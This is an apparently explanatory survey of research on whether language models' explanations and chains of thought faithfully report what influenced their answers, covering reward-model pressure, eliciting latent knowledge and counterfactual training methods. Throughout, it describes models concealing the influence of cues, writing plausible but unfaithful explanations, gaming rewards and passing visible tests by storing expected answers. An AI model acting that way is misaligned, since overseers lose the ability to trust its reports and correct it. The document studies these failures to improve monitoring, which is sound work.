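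The researchers first tested how a reward model scores different responses. For each of 200 problems, a larger model wrote a wrong response, a correct one that admitted using the book, and a correct one that did not. The reward model scored both kinds of correct response above the wrong ones, but it scored those with an admission lower than those without. When the researchers removed the instruction not to use the book, correct responses scored highly with or without an admission. The reward model was therefore penalizing admitted disobedience, which is reasonable.

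They then used reward models to steer Llama 3.1 8B in two ways. In best-of-N selection, Llama writes N responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Llama does not change, so this isolates the effect of the reward model's scoring. The table compares a single response with the best of 16, chosen by a 27-billion-parameter reward model.

| | Math Book: correct | Math Book: cue admitted | BiasQA: stereotypical | BiasQA: cue admitted |
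|---|---|---|---|---|
| One response, with the cue | 75.2% | 2.7% | 56.7% | 23.3% |
| One response, without the cue | 56.4% | 0.1% | 49.1% | 9.8% |
| Best of 16, with the cue | 93.6% | 1.7% | 72.4% | 30.3% |
| Best of 16, without the cue | 78.6% | 0.0% | 51.5% | 8.1% |

In Math Book, accuracy with the solution rose from 75.2% to 93.6%, while admissions of using it fell from 2.7% to 1.7%. Ferreira and colleagues see this as a growing potential for deceptive responses, but accuracy rose even more without the solution, from 56.4% to 78.6%, because the reward model is good at picking correct answers. The advantage from having the solution therefore shrank from 18.8 to 15.0 percentage points. The fall in admissions amounts to two or three responses out of 254, which could be chance. The Math Book result does clearly show that having the solution raised accuracy by at least 15 points, even though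 the model almost never mentioned using it.

BiasQA gives better evidence that selection increases reliance on the cue. The effect of the profession on stereotypical answers grew from 7.6 to 20.9 points, while admissions rose by only 7 points. Llama 3.2 3B, a smaller model, showed the same pattern in Math Book. Its advantage from the solution grew from 11.8 to 17.5 points, while its admissions fell from 3.0% to 2.2%.

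The second method was preference training, which does change the model. For each prompt, the researchers sampled ten responses and trained the model to make the highest-scoring one more likely relative to the lowest-scoring one. They did this with two reward models and tested the result with two ways of generating answers. In seven of the eight comparisons, the cue's effect on the answers grew, while its effect on admissions grew by less or shrank.

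They also measured the share of explanations that were unfaithful, meaning that the explanation did not mention using the cue even though the answer was correct (or stereotypical) only when the cue was in the prompt. With greedy decoding, training with the larger reward model raised this share from 24.8% to 27.2% in Math Book and from 13.7% to 20.8% in BiasQA. The smaller reward model raised it slightly in Math Book but not in BiasQA. The damage from a text-only reward therefore depends on the judge, as the argument implies.

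### Telling the reward model what caused the answer

As a remedy, Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model some of the missing information. They rerun the prompt without the cue and compare the model's two answers. If the comparison suggests that the cue affected the answer, they add a sentence to the original response before the reward model scores it. In Math Book, the sentence is "I acknowledge that I used the SOLUTIONS part of the MATH BOOK."

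They tried two rules for adding the sentence. The broad rule adds it whenever the answers with and without the cue differ. The narrow rule adds it only if the answer was correct (or stereotypical) with the cue but not without it. The broad rule can be applied without knowing the correct answer, but it also flags answers that changed for incidental reasons.

With the narrow rule, best-of-16 accuracy in Math Book fell from 93.6% to 87.5%, which removed 41% of the advantage the solution had given. In BiasQA, stereotypical answers fell from 72.4% to 57.5%, which removed 71% of the profession's effect. The broad rule removed only 9% and 32%, respectively. Adding the sentence to every response, as a check, made little difference, so the improvement must have come from the information about which responses had relied on the cue, not from the wording.

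But with the narrow rule, the selected responses admitted using the cue at almost the same rates as before, 1.8% in Math Book and 29.0% in BiasQA. As the worked case shows, this is because the researchers added the sentence to a flagged response whether or not the explanation already admitted using the cue. A model was therefore penalized for using the cue but gained nothing by admitting it.

Preference training had mixed results. In BiasQA, unfaithful explanations fell from 20.8% to 10.7% with the broad rule and 12.3% with the narrow one, and admissions rose by about 4 to 5 points. In Math Book, unfaithful explanations rose from 27.2% to 28.3% with the broad rule but fell to 23.6% with the narrow one, and admissions fell from 4.3% to about 3%. The training thus reduced unfaithful explanations mainly by making the model rely less on the cue.

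The method also requires the developer to know which cue to remove, to remove it without changing anything else, and to write a suitable sentence for it. This is easy when the cue is a solution in a marked section of the prompt, and much harder when it is a subtle influence that nobody has thought of. In a preliminary test on questions about software, models trained on Math Book with the narrow rule relied less on the solutions in three of four comparisons, but their admission rates hardly changed.

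### When the true account scores well too

A text-only reward does no harm when the judge prefers the true explanation, but the explanation is then faithful only by coincidence. For example, if a user allows the model to consult the book, the model loses no reward by admitting that it did. It also loses none by describing its actual reasoning when that is the reasoning a reader would find most convincing.

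The argument also fails if the reward ignores the explanation. Developers of reasoning models often reward only the final answer, so a response gets the same reward whether or not it mentions that the model followed the professor. Chua and Evans compared DeepSeek-R1, which learned mainly from such rewards, with DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base model. When the professor's opinion had changed the answer, R1 described its influence 59% of the time and V3 only 7%.

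This fits the argument, but the two models differ in other ways. R1 writes out much more of its reasoning, and weighing the professor's opinion in writing may help it answer well. A neutral reward also doesn't guarantee faithful reports. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* cites research in which rewarding correct answers improved faithfulness at first, but the gains soon plateaued. The research also found that models exploited flaws in their rewards without mentioning it, even though nobody had trained them against a monitor.

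A chain of thought has some further protection on hard problems, because the model will get more answers wrong if it replaces steps it needs with a more attractive story. An explanation that the model writes afterwards doesn't have this protection.

Ordinary training evidently still produces some faithful explanations. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, inserted words into prompts and checked whether models' explanations mentioned those words more often when they had changed the answer. Across 75 models from 13 families, larger and more capable models did better on every measure. The pressure towards plausible accounts is therefore only one of several influences on explanations. It should have the most effect when the true reason for an answer is embarrassing, complicated or against the rules, and these cases often matter most to someone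 checking a model.

### Imitating explanations that people wrote

Instead of using a judge, a developer could fine-tune the model on explanations written by people. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduced e-SNLI, a dataset of about 570,000 such explanations. Each explains why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

The people who wrote these explanations knew the sentences and the correct answer, but nothing about how a particular model would reach its answer. Supervised fine-tuning raises

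P(e | x, a)

where e is the human explanation, x is the pair of sentences and a is the answer. The explanation would have been the same if the model had reached the answer by a completely different route. Information about its own route therefore doesn't help the model predict the explanation, and training doesn't encourage the model to use it. The model learns what people usually write about such sentences.

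*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition under which an explanation can argue soundly for the right answer without accurately describing how the model decided. Better writers or stricter quality checks would improve the arguments without making them describe that process.

A model's explanation can sound plausible but leave out what changed its answer. In an example from Siegel and colleagues, a model with 72 billion parameters read about an older man sweeping the ground while someone in a red coat enters a building, and had to say whether it follows that the man is outdoors. It gave this a probability of 0.2%, which rose to 93.8% when the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building". The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. A person might well have given that explanation, but would not have thought to cite the colour of the building.

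Imitation can still produce faithful explanations when people and models solve a problem in the same way. It can also help by changing how a model works. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on responses written by R1. Chua and Evans found that this model described the professor's influence 48% of the time, while the original Llama almost never did. R1's responses also contained no information about Llama's decisions, but they probably taught Llama to weigh considerations in writing before answering, so the professor's opinion appeared in the text before the answer. Copying explanations for answers already given would not have this effect.

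Cheah and colleagues point out that whether an explanation is faithful depends on the decisions of the particular model, so labels made for one model may be wrong for another. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore built its target explanations from the words that had most influenced the model's own predictions.

### What the model knows and what a human would believe

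The Alignment Research Center calls a more general form of this problem "eliciting latent knowledge" (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose predicted pictures look good. In some plans, the diamond disappears and someone tampers with the camera so that the picture looks normal. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow represent the tampering. The question is how to train the system to tell people about the tampering.

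The obvious method is to train the system to answer questions about simple cases in which people are sure what happened, but two different ways of answering fit this training. A "direct translator" reports what the system itself represents about the vault, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and answers with that. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares them on two cases that look the same on camera.

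| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The diamond is gone, and the picture is false | The diamond | No | Yes |

If people label every training case correctly, the direct translator and the human simulator both get a perfect score, so the training data can't determine which one the system learns. If tampering fools them in 3 of 100 cases, the direct translator matches 97 of their labels and the human simulator matches all 100. Labelling errors therefore favour the simulator if they follow a pattern, but random errors favour neither because no model can learn to predict them.

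Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that maximizes the training reward will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Even if the feedback is perfect during training, the system may still learn to simulate the evaluator if the evaluator would make mistakes in some situation outside training.

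The second result establishes only a risk, because it assumes that the training method does not favour any of the systems that perform equally well. Real training may favour one way of answering over another, for example because the model already tends to answer honestly or because translating its own information is simpler than modelling a human. The proof also covers only ideal systems that always choose the best policy, which no real model does. Friedl and colleagues do not rule out methods that use more than a system's behaviour, such as evidence from its internal computation.

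The distinction also applies to self-reports if the hidden fact is how the model reached its answer. Like the normal picture from the vault, an explanation that cites temple mounds looks the same to the judge whatever the hidden fact is. A model that writes the explanation a reader would believe corresponds to the human simulator. Nisbett and Wilson's participants did something similar when they explained their judgments with the same theories that observers used.

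In one way, self-reports are a harder case than the vault, where people can set up simple situations and be sure of the truth. A judge who reads only text seldom knows for certain why a model gave an answer, so the judge regularly makes mistakes during training, and they follow a pattern that the model can learn.

Rewarding reports for looking more informative does not help. One proposal submitted for the Alignment Research Center's prizes would reward answers that vary more from case to case, since the direct translator distinguishes situations that the human simulator treats alike. The Center replied that a system could pass this test by choosing at random among answers consistent with the picture. A model rewarded for detailed and varied explanations could likewise invent different details each time.

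Unlike in the vault example, a developer training self-reports can use counterfactual tests to compute rewards from what the model does instead of from how its explanation reads. These tests cover only the edits that someone has thought to try.

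## Making labels from the model's own counterfactual behaviour

To compute a reward from a counterfactual test, a developer doesn't need to know how the model reached its answer, only whether adding a cue changed it. The procedure has five steps:

1. Write two versions of a question that are identical except that one contains a cue.
2. Run the model on both versions and record the influence I, which is 1 if the two answers differ and 0 if they agree.
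3. Have the model explain its answer to the version with the cue. Record the mention M, which is 1 if the explanation mentions the cue and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Give the explanation a reward of 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise.
5. Train the model to make rewarded explanations more likely, and repeat with other questions.

To earn the reward, an explanation must mention the professor if the professor's opinion changed the answer from "Mississippian" to "Hohokam", and must leave the professor out if the model answers "Hohokam" with or without that opinion.

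*Position* (2026), which argues for training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a variant that starts from the report. The developer edits the prompt to change the factors given as decisive in a chain of thought, then checks whether the model behaves as that reasoning implies. This can expose reasons that the model made up, whereas the five steps above only test reports about cues that the developer chose.

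### Silence can earn a high reward

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 cases and the cue changes the answer in 100 of them. One model never mentions the cue. Another reports correctly in 80% of the cases where the cue changed the answer and 80% of those where it didn't.

| | Never mentions the cue | Right in 80% of both groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cue mattered, mentioned | 0 | 80 |
| Cue mattered, not mentioned | 100 | 20 |
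| Cue didn't matter, mentioned | 0 | 180 |
| Cue didn't matter, not mentioned | 900 | 720 |
| Average reward | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| G-mean | 0 | 0.80 |
| Phi-CCT | 0 | 0.41 |

The silent model earns the higher reward, although its explanations never reveal an influence. The last two rows show measures that avoid this problem.

G-mean is the geometric mean of the success rates in the two groups:

G-mean = √(share mentioned when the cue mattered × share not mentioned when it didn't)

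For the silent model, this is √(0 × 1) = 0. For the other model, it is √(0.8 × 0.8) = 0.80.

Phi-CCT, a measure from Siegel, Heess and colleagues, is the correlation between influence and mention over a whole dataset. If a, b, c and d are the four counts in the order of the table, it equals

(ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

For the second model, this gives (80 × 720 − 20 × 180) / √(100 × 900 × 260 × 740), or about 0.41. For the silent model, mention never varies, so the formula gives zero divided by zero, which is shown in the table as no correlation by the usual convention.

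A correlation needs many cases, so it can't score a single explanation during training. The developer can keep the simple reward and balance the cases instead. With 500 cases of each kind, the silent model earns 0.50 and the other model still earns 0.80, so the order of the rewards reverses. The other model's success rates haven't changed, so its G-mean stays at 0.80, but its Phi-CCT rises from 0.41 to 0.60. This makes correlations hard to compare across datasets with different shares of influential cases.

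Balancing the dataset also affects how readily a model learns to mention a cue. A model maximizes its reward by mentioning the cue whenever the probability that it mattered is above one half. If the cue matters in only one case in ten, the model needs strong evidence to pass that threshold, and with weak evidence it does best by omitting the cue. In a balanced dataset, even weak evidence that the cue mattered is enough.

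The same model may then mention cues too often in ordinary use. If the cue matters in 10% of real cases, a model that still follows the rule it learned from balanced data will mention the cue even when the chance that it mattered is barely above 10%. Even the second model in the table makes 180 false mentions and only 80 true ones, so a mention does not prove that the cue had an influence.

### A second model as the test

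Checking whether a report mentions the cue is a crude way to judge it. In Counterfactual Simulation Training, Hase and Potts reward a chain of thought if it helps a second model, the simulator, predict what the first model would do. The simulator reads the question with the cue, the first model's reasoning and its answer, then predicts how the first model would answer the question without the cue.

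All the questions have two options. If the reasoning states that the model would have chosen Mississippian but is deferring to the professor, the simulator will probably predict Mississippian, and rerunning the model shows whether that prediction is right. If the reasoning falsely attributes the answer to the professor, the simulator will predict a change that does not happen in the rerun. Omissions and false attributions therefore both tend to lower the score.

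Hase and Potts compare this prediction with that of a simulator that doesn't see the reasoning, as Mayne, Kang and colleagues do. They give an example five times the usual weight in training when the reasoning turns a wrong prediction into a right one, or the reverse.

This weighting can also make models follow cues more often. Without the reasoning, the simulators rarely guess that a cue changed the answer, so the reasoning can usually improve their predictions only when a cue did change it. Training on those examples makes the model more likely to disclose the cue, but also more likely to follow it. Hase and Potts found that weights above five could increase cue-following. A lower weight could reduce it and still improve the simulators' predictions.

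The main results come from models with up to 235 billion parameters. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the simulator's G-mean rose by 31 to 48 percentage points on four sets of questions about logic, ethics and law, and by about 35 points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. On the logic questions, the simulator recognized 12% of the real influences before training and 87% afterwards, with false alarms below 3%. The simulator that saw only the answers did not improve, so the gain came from the reasoning text.

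Some of the improvement carried over to new cues and questions. Hase and Potts trained on six cues and tested on six others, where the G-mean reached 0.81. They also trained a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, on MMLU and tested it on medical exam questions, where its G-mean rose from 0.25 to 0.72. Accuracy in answering the questions usually fell by no more than one or two points.

Instructions alone helped much less than training. The best prompt, which described exactly how the simulation test worked, raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by about 11 points, compared with about 36 points for training. The model could therefore disclose some influences before this training when asked in the right way.

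### Rewriting reasoning that leaves out the cue

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the kinds of report that a model sometimes writes. If a model mentions an influential cue with probability p, the chance that at least one of n sampled reports mentions it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that at least one of 16 samples mentions the cue is 81% if the model mentions it one time in ten, but only 15% if it does so one time in a hundred. When every sample omits the cue, all of them earn a reward of 0, so a method that learns by comparing samples gets no training signal.

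Hase and Potts fill this gap by having an untrained copy of the model rewrite any reasoning that misleads the simulator, so that the reasoning states whether the cue mattered. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction. Training then raises the probability of the successful version and lowers that of the original.

On MMLU, rewriting reached a G-mean of 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning alone took more than ten. On new cues, the G-mean was 81% with rewriting and about 67% without it. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 to 187 words, presumably because longer texts were more likely to contain something useful to the simulator. Rewriting left the length almost unchanged, so models can disclose a cue without writing more.

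An earlier method, verbalization fine-tuning, also used rewriting. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) addressed reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way that the developer did not intend. They trained models to acknowledge the influence of cues, then put them through a round of reinforcement learning in which new cues indicated which wrong answers would earn a high reward. Matthew Siegel's summary for the company Scale AI, *Beyond the Black Box* (2025), reports that models disclosed 94% of such shortcuts with the method, up from 11%.

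These rates don't count false attributions. Verbalization fine-tuning uses rewritten examples in which the model follows a cue and attributes its answer to it, while Counterfactual Simulation Training also includes cases in which the cue had no effect. When Hase and Potts applied both methods to gpt-oss-120b on MMLU, Counterfactual Simulation Training, their own method, raised the G-mean by 27 points and verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. Their method caught more influences and caused fewer false alarms. But they compared the methods on multiple-choice questions, not on the later reward hacking for which Turpin and colleagues designed verbalization fine-tuning.

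### Where simulation training stops working

Cues are convenient to test because the developer knows in advance which part of the prompt to remove. Hase and Potts also tried more general counterfactuals, using related questions written by a language model. A related question might ask for the least likely outcome instead of the most likely, or replace a mixture of minerals with a mixture of gases. They kept only the questions on which the simulator and the trained model disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator had to rely on the reasoning.

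On these questions, training improved the simulator's accuracy by only about 2 points. The gain did not always come from better reasoning. On two of the four datasets, the simulator without access to the reasoning also improved, which means the model's answers had become easier to predict. There was no gain on MMLU.

Another experiment suggests a reason. Hase and Potts moved the cue from the question the model explained to the one whose answer the simulator had to predict, so the model had to describe how it would react to a cue it couldn't see. It learned to discuss one of the training cues but had to guess which one would come up. General counterfactuals may cause the same difficulty, since a short explanation can't cover every way a question might change.

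The method also failed on cues that argue against an answer, such as a comment next to an option that reads "INCORRECT answer, do not show to LLM". Such cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers almost as often as cues in favour of an option did (18% versus 22%). Training raised the G-mean from 34% to 72% for cues in favour, but only from 53% to 57% for cues against.

Hase and Potts trained and tested on the same four cues against an option, so this was not just a failure to transfer from one kind of cue to the other. The model learned to report perfectly on the training questions but still did poorly on new ones. Hase and Potts point to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly. Whatever the cause, the result counts against the idea that the training gave the model a general ability to notice what had changed its answer, because such an ability should work for arguments in both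 directions.

### Detecting an influence and disclosing it

In Counterfactual Simulation Training, the report is part of the reasoning that precedes the answer. Cheah and colleagues applied a counterfactual reward to explanations that a model writes after answering, in a fresh context. They inserted either a random word, as in "the bike is robustly tied to a sign", or someone's opinion in favour of a wrong answer, such as "My colleague said the answer is C."

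They first trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The training data contained equal numbers of influential and non-influential insertions. On new questions from the same datasets, the correlation between Qwen's replies and the true influence rose from 0.24 to 0.55 for random words and from −0.05 to 0.59 for opinions. These figures come from the paper's tables, which differ from its text in places, most seriously about Llama.

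This supervised fine-tuning taught the models to detect influences but did not teach them to disclose those influences. When explaining their answers, they often made generic statements, such as that the word had not affected the decision. Detection also did not transfer well to other datasets.

Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 whenever influence and mention agreed. For each prompt, they sampled 16 explanations and scored each relative to the others. The table gives the resulting Phi-CCT scores.

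| Insertion and model | Before training | After training | After training, on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words, Llama | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Random words, Qwen | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Opinions, Llama | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Opinions, Qwen | 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.69 |

The models now disclosed influences in ordinary explanations, and their answers to the yes-or-no question also improved modestly. Disclosure may not require reinforcement learning, though. The supervised training had used one-word replies without explanations, and Hase and Potts taught disclosure mostly by training on rewritten text. The training method may therefore matter less than whether the examples are the kind of report the developer wants.

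Cheah and colleagues describe the transfer to other datasets as consistent, but their figures support this only for opinions, and the support is strong only for Qwen. For random words, the scores on other datasets are close to zero.

One feature of the opinions could explain the difference: they always favoured a wrong answer, and the model could see both the opinion and its own answer when it wrote the explanation. It could therefore have learned to mention an opinion whenever the two agreed, a shortcut that doesn't exist for a random word. Zhou and colleagues tested this rule and found a balanced accuracy of 0.76 to 0.89. In a balanced dataset with equal error rates in both groups, Phi-CCT scores of 0.61 to 0.69 correspond to an accuracy of about 80 to 85%, which is within that range. The rule could therefore have produced scores like Cheah and colleagues', but the models and questions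 were different, so this doesn't prove that their models used it.

Training on one kind of insertion transferred only weakly to the other. The paper's text reports that Llama scored 0.18 on opinions after training on random words, and interprets this as a sign that the model had learned an abstract link between influence and disclosure. But the results table gives 0.18 for the opposite direction, training on opinions and testing on random words. For training on random words and testing on opinions, it gives 0.06, compared with 0.04 before training. Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction.

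The labels may also have gone out of date during training, which makes all these scores harder to interpret.

### Checks for reward gaming

A model could learn to earn this reward in unwanted ways, and Cheah and colleagues looked for three of them:

- **Always or never mentioning the insertion.** In a balanced dataset, either habit earns an average reward of 0.50 and shows no correlation between influence and mention.
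- **Writing less.** A short explanation is less likely to mention a harmless word by accident. The explanations did become shorter, especially when they did not mention the insertion.
- **Copying the prompt.** An explanation that repeats much of the question will contain the inserted word. The researchers measured the share of words in each explanation that also appeared in the prompt and found no significant increase in correct disclosures.

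They conclude that the models had not simply learned to copy, but acknowledge that shorter explanations may leave out context a human overseer needs.

These checks do not test whether a mention is informative. A program assigned the reward by looking for forms of the inserted word. In one example, Qwen had to judge whether a cyclist riding down the road was fixing his bike. The colleague's opinion had changed Qwen's answer from "no" to "maybe". After training, Qwen argued for "maybe" on the evidence and added, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This received the full reward, although a reader would think Qwen had judged the question independently and agreed with the colleague. Chua and Evans would not have counted it, because they require a description of the cue's effect.

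The program could also miss an informative explanation. In another example, the researchers had inserted "smilingly" into a statement about a model at a photo shoot, and Qwen's answer changed from "yes" to "maybe". Before training, Qwen explained that the statement introduced the idea of smiling, which the original description did not mention. The program did not count this as a mention of "smilingly", so the reward was 0. After training on opinions, Qwen gave nearly the same explanation but used the word "smilingly", and the reward was 1. So some of the measured improvement may come from changes in wording.

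A bare mention of a cue is less likely to score well with a simulator, because the simulator has to predict an answer. But it can still reward a statement that the model reached through a shortcut. In Hase and Potts's experiments, 80% of the cues favoured a wrong answer, so a model could often correctly report that it had followed a cue because its answer looked wrong.

### When the reward measures the wrong change

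The edit that produces the label has to isolate what the developer cares about. Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*, show what can happen when it doesn't. They studied an assistant that follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice at about 13% of these points. An overseer may want to know why such an assistant stayed silent as well as why it spoke.

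They trained Qwen3-8B to reason before each decision and tried to make the decision depend on that reasoning. The reward was

r = correct × (1 + 0.3 × dependence)

where "correct" is 1 for a right decision and 0 for a wrong one, and "dependence" is 1 if cutting the reasoning short changed the decision. A right decision therefore earned 1.3 if it depended on the complete reasoning and 1 if it did not.

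Adding the dependence reward made no measurable difference. On a measure that gives equal weight to speaking and staying silent, the original model scored 0.536, a model trained only for correct decisions scored 0.520, and the model with the dependence reward scored 0.549. When Mendi and Bent repeated the training with different random seeds, the results varied more between runs than between rewards. None of their tests of faithfulness showed a clear improvement.

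A control experiment showed why the reward was a poor guide. When Mendi and Bent replaced the missing part of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, more decisions changed than when they cut it off. The filler contained no reasons, so these changes could not have come from losing particular arguments.

Without reasoning, this model speaks in 98.9% of the moments when it should stay silent, compared with 23.2% when it reasons. Disrupting the reasoning pushes it back towards speaking at those moments. The reward therefore depended largely on whether the model had reasoning text in the usual format, and a model could earn it without paying more attention to what the text said.

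The content did have some effect. Keeping the first half of the original reasoning brought decisions closer to those with the full reasoning than filler did. A better reward could use this comparison and give credit only when the content changes the decision more than filler would.

Mendi and Bent also had a problem with identical samples. When all eight attempts at a prompt led to the same wrong decision, none received any reward, so the training could not correct the model's most confident mistakes.

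The explanations nevertheless became more plausible. The share that named the right kind of reason to speak, such as a factual error in the conversation, rose from 38% before training to 47% with the dependence reward. A developer who checked only whether the reasons were sensible would have concluded that the training had worked.

### Learning which word matters

Counterfactual labels can also be much more specific than yes or no. In *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, Doi and colleagues trained models to identify the most important word in a text. They blanked out each word in turn and measured how far the probability of the model's original answer fell:

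influence of word w = P(answer | full text) − P(answer | text without w)

The word with the largest fall became the basis for target explanations in three styles. For the sentence "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the three targets are:

- **Attribution:** name the most important word, "hate".
- **Redaction:** repeat the sentence with that word blanked out.
- **Counterfactual:** replace the word so that the answer should change, as in "I love waking up early."

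An explanation counts as faithful if editing the text in the way it indicates changes the model's answer. This test is hard to pass because removing one word often doesn't change the answer. Even the target explanations passed only about 30 to 44% of the time, depending on the style and model, though they passed more often than the models' own explanations.

Supervised fine-tuning on these targets usually helped. For a 13-billion-parameter model classifying the sentiment of social media posts, the share of faithful explanations rose from 14% to 26% for attribution, from 11% to 20% for redaction, and from 30% to 60% for counterfactuals. A few results got worse on other tasks. Training on the correct classification answers brought little or no improvement, so practice at the task does not explain the gains.

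Learning one style also improved the others. A model trained only to name the important word became better at blanking it out and replacing it, although those styles require a whole sentence. This suggests the model had learned something about which words mattered, not just a format. Transfer to new tasks was weaker. Training on sentiment raised attribution scores by 7 percentage points on logic questions and 4 on news topics, but models trained on the other two styles struggled with new tasks.

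Doi and colleagues also checked whether the trained model was using a fixed list of words. It tended to name emotional words and negations when explaining sentiment, and words such as "Iraq" and "Google" when explaining news topics. This rules out a single list for all tasks. But a person who had never seen the model would probably choose similar words, so the model could be applying general knowledge about which words matter for a task.

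Counterfactual labels can also train one model to explain another. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an explainer model to account for a reward model's scores. The explainer read two responses and proposed features that might account for the difference in their scores. The researchers added each feature to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one, then checked whether the scores moved as expected. They trained the explainer to prefer features that passed both tests.

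For one reward model, this raised the share of proposed features that passed both tests from 32% to 48%. The explainer learned only from the reward model's scores and had no access to its internal computation. An improvement after training on counterfactual labels therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to use information about itself that others lack.

### Changed reasoning or an added remark?

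A chain of thought that mentions the cue may describe how the cue changed the answer, or it may give the usual justification and add a true remark about the cue. In one of Hase and Potts's examples, the question is how strongly the Sun would pull on Mars if the Sun's mass doubled. The right answer is twice as much, but a comment in the prompt marks "four times as much" as correct. Before training, gpt-oss-120b simply stated that the marked answer was correct. After training, it worked out that the force would double, wrote that the comment "seems wrong physically", and gave the marked answer anyway.

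This reasoning follows the rewriting instructions, which tell the model to start with the reasoning from the run without the cue, then state that it will change its answer because of the cue, and end with the answer it originally gave. The reruns can't confirm that the model first reached the answer from the run without the cue and then changed its mind, so a rewritten chain of thought can be correct about the cue's influence and still contain an invented sequence of steps.

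Training on such text may lead the model to actually follow the sequence the text describes. The trained model writes its reasoning before it answers, so it can work out the right answer in the text and then switch because of the sentence about the comment. But the prompt may instead have determined the answer from the start, in which case that sentence has no effect on it, and the simulator makes the same prediction in both cases.

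The difference matters when a monitor relies on the reasoning to reveal a plan, because the text must then contain the steps that led to the action. A user deciding whether to discount an answer needs only a true statement that the professor changed it.

Researchers can distinguish the two cases by changing the cue in one place at a time and seeing which change affects the answer. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) did this in *Faithfulness as Information Flow* with a small model trained on arithmetic problems. Each prompt contained a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model increasingly copied the guess but seldom wrote it in its reasoning.

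Jia and colleagues kept the reward the same but changed how training updates the model. In their most successful method, only the computation at the reasoning tokens contributes directly to the weight updates. This favours improving the reasoning over learning to go straight from the prompt to the answer. This method and three related ones made the guess appear in the reasoning much more often.

The researchers then changed the guess either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and measured how far the probabilities of the answers shifted. If R is the size of the shift from changing the reasoning and P the shift from changing the prompt, their score is

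(R − P) / (R + P)

A score of 1 means only the guess in the reasoning affected the answer, and −1 means only the guess in the prompt did. With ordinary training, the score became more and more negative. With three of the four new methods, it stayed near zero or above, so in those models the guess in the reasoning helped determine the answer.

However, Jia and colleagues counted the guessed number as mentioned whenever it appeared in the reasoning, even if the text did not credit the professor. A reader could therefore see the number that led to the answer without learning where it came from.

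Making an influence visible also did not necessarily reduce it. In another experiment, a model had to repair faulty programs and earned its reward by passing visible tests. It learned to pass nearly all of them, often by storing the expected answers in a table, but it passed only about 32% of the hidden tests. Three of the new methods made the model mention this shortcut in its reasoning much more often, but the model kept using the shortcut.

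These methods can in principle be combined with counterfactual rewards, because they change how the model learns from a reward, not the reward itself. A researcher could also apply the same kind of test to Counterfactual Simulation Training by replacing the sentence in which the model defers to the professor with neutral text of the same length, leaving the professor's opinion in the prompt, and having the model answer again. If the answer returned to Mississippian, the sentence had helped cause the switch to Hohokam. If the model still chose Hohokam, the sentence probably did not contribute to the switch.

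## Keeping reports true while the model changes

Developers usually make counterfactual labels by rerunning the model before they train it, but the training then changes the model's answers as well as its reports. For example, the model might be labeled as switching its answer from Hohokam to Mississippian when the professor's opinion is removed. If the model stops deferring to professors during training, that label becomes false, and a model that has learned it will report its old behavior.

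An overall accuracy score can hide the fact that a model's reports describe its old behaviour. Suppose training changes how a model behaves on 200 of 1,000 questions. If its reports still described its old behaviour perfectly, they would be correct on the other 800 questions and score 80%. Only the 200 changed cases show whether the reports describe the old model or the new one.

Cheah and colleagues argue that developers can't compute labels once and reuse them at later training steps or for other models. If they are right, training a model to report on itself takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to keep rerunning the model on edited prompts to get new labels.

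Early evidence suggested that reports can track changes in a model's behaviour without new labels. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-4o to predict properties of its own answers, such as the second character. They then trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without asking it anything about itself. On new prompts where GPT-4o's answers had changed, its predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

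### Fixed labels and a penalty for drift

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a model's behaviour drifts during report training. The researchers showed a model a prompt with a cue and asked how its answer would change without the cue. A correct report must state whether the answer would change and what it would be, as in "The response would change to B." Before training, Qwen3-8B got only 14 to 18% of these reports right, even with examples in the prompt.

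The training minimizes the sum of two terms, averaged over the training examples:

loss = −log p(labelled report | question) + λ × KL(p₀ ‖ p)

The first term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on reports about the original model. The second penalizes changes in behaviour. Here p₀ stands for the original model's probabilities for its answers, p for the current model's, and

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) × log(p₀(y) / p(y))

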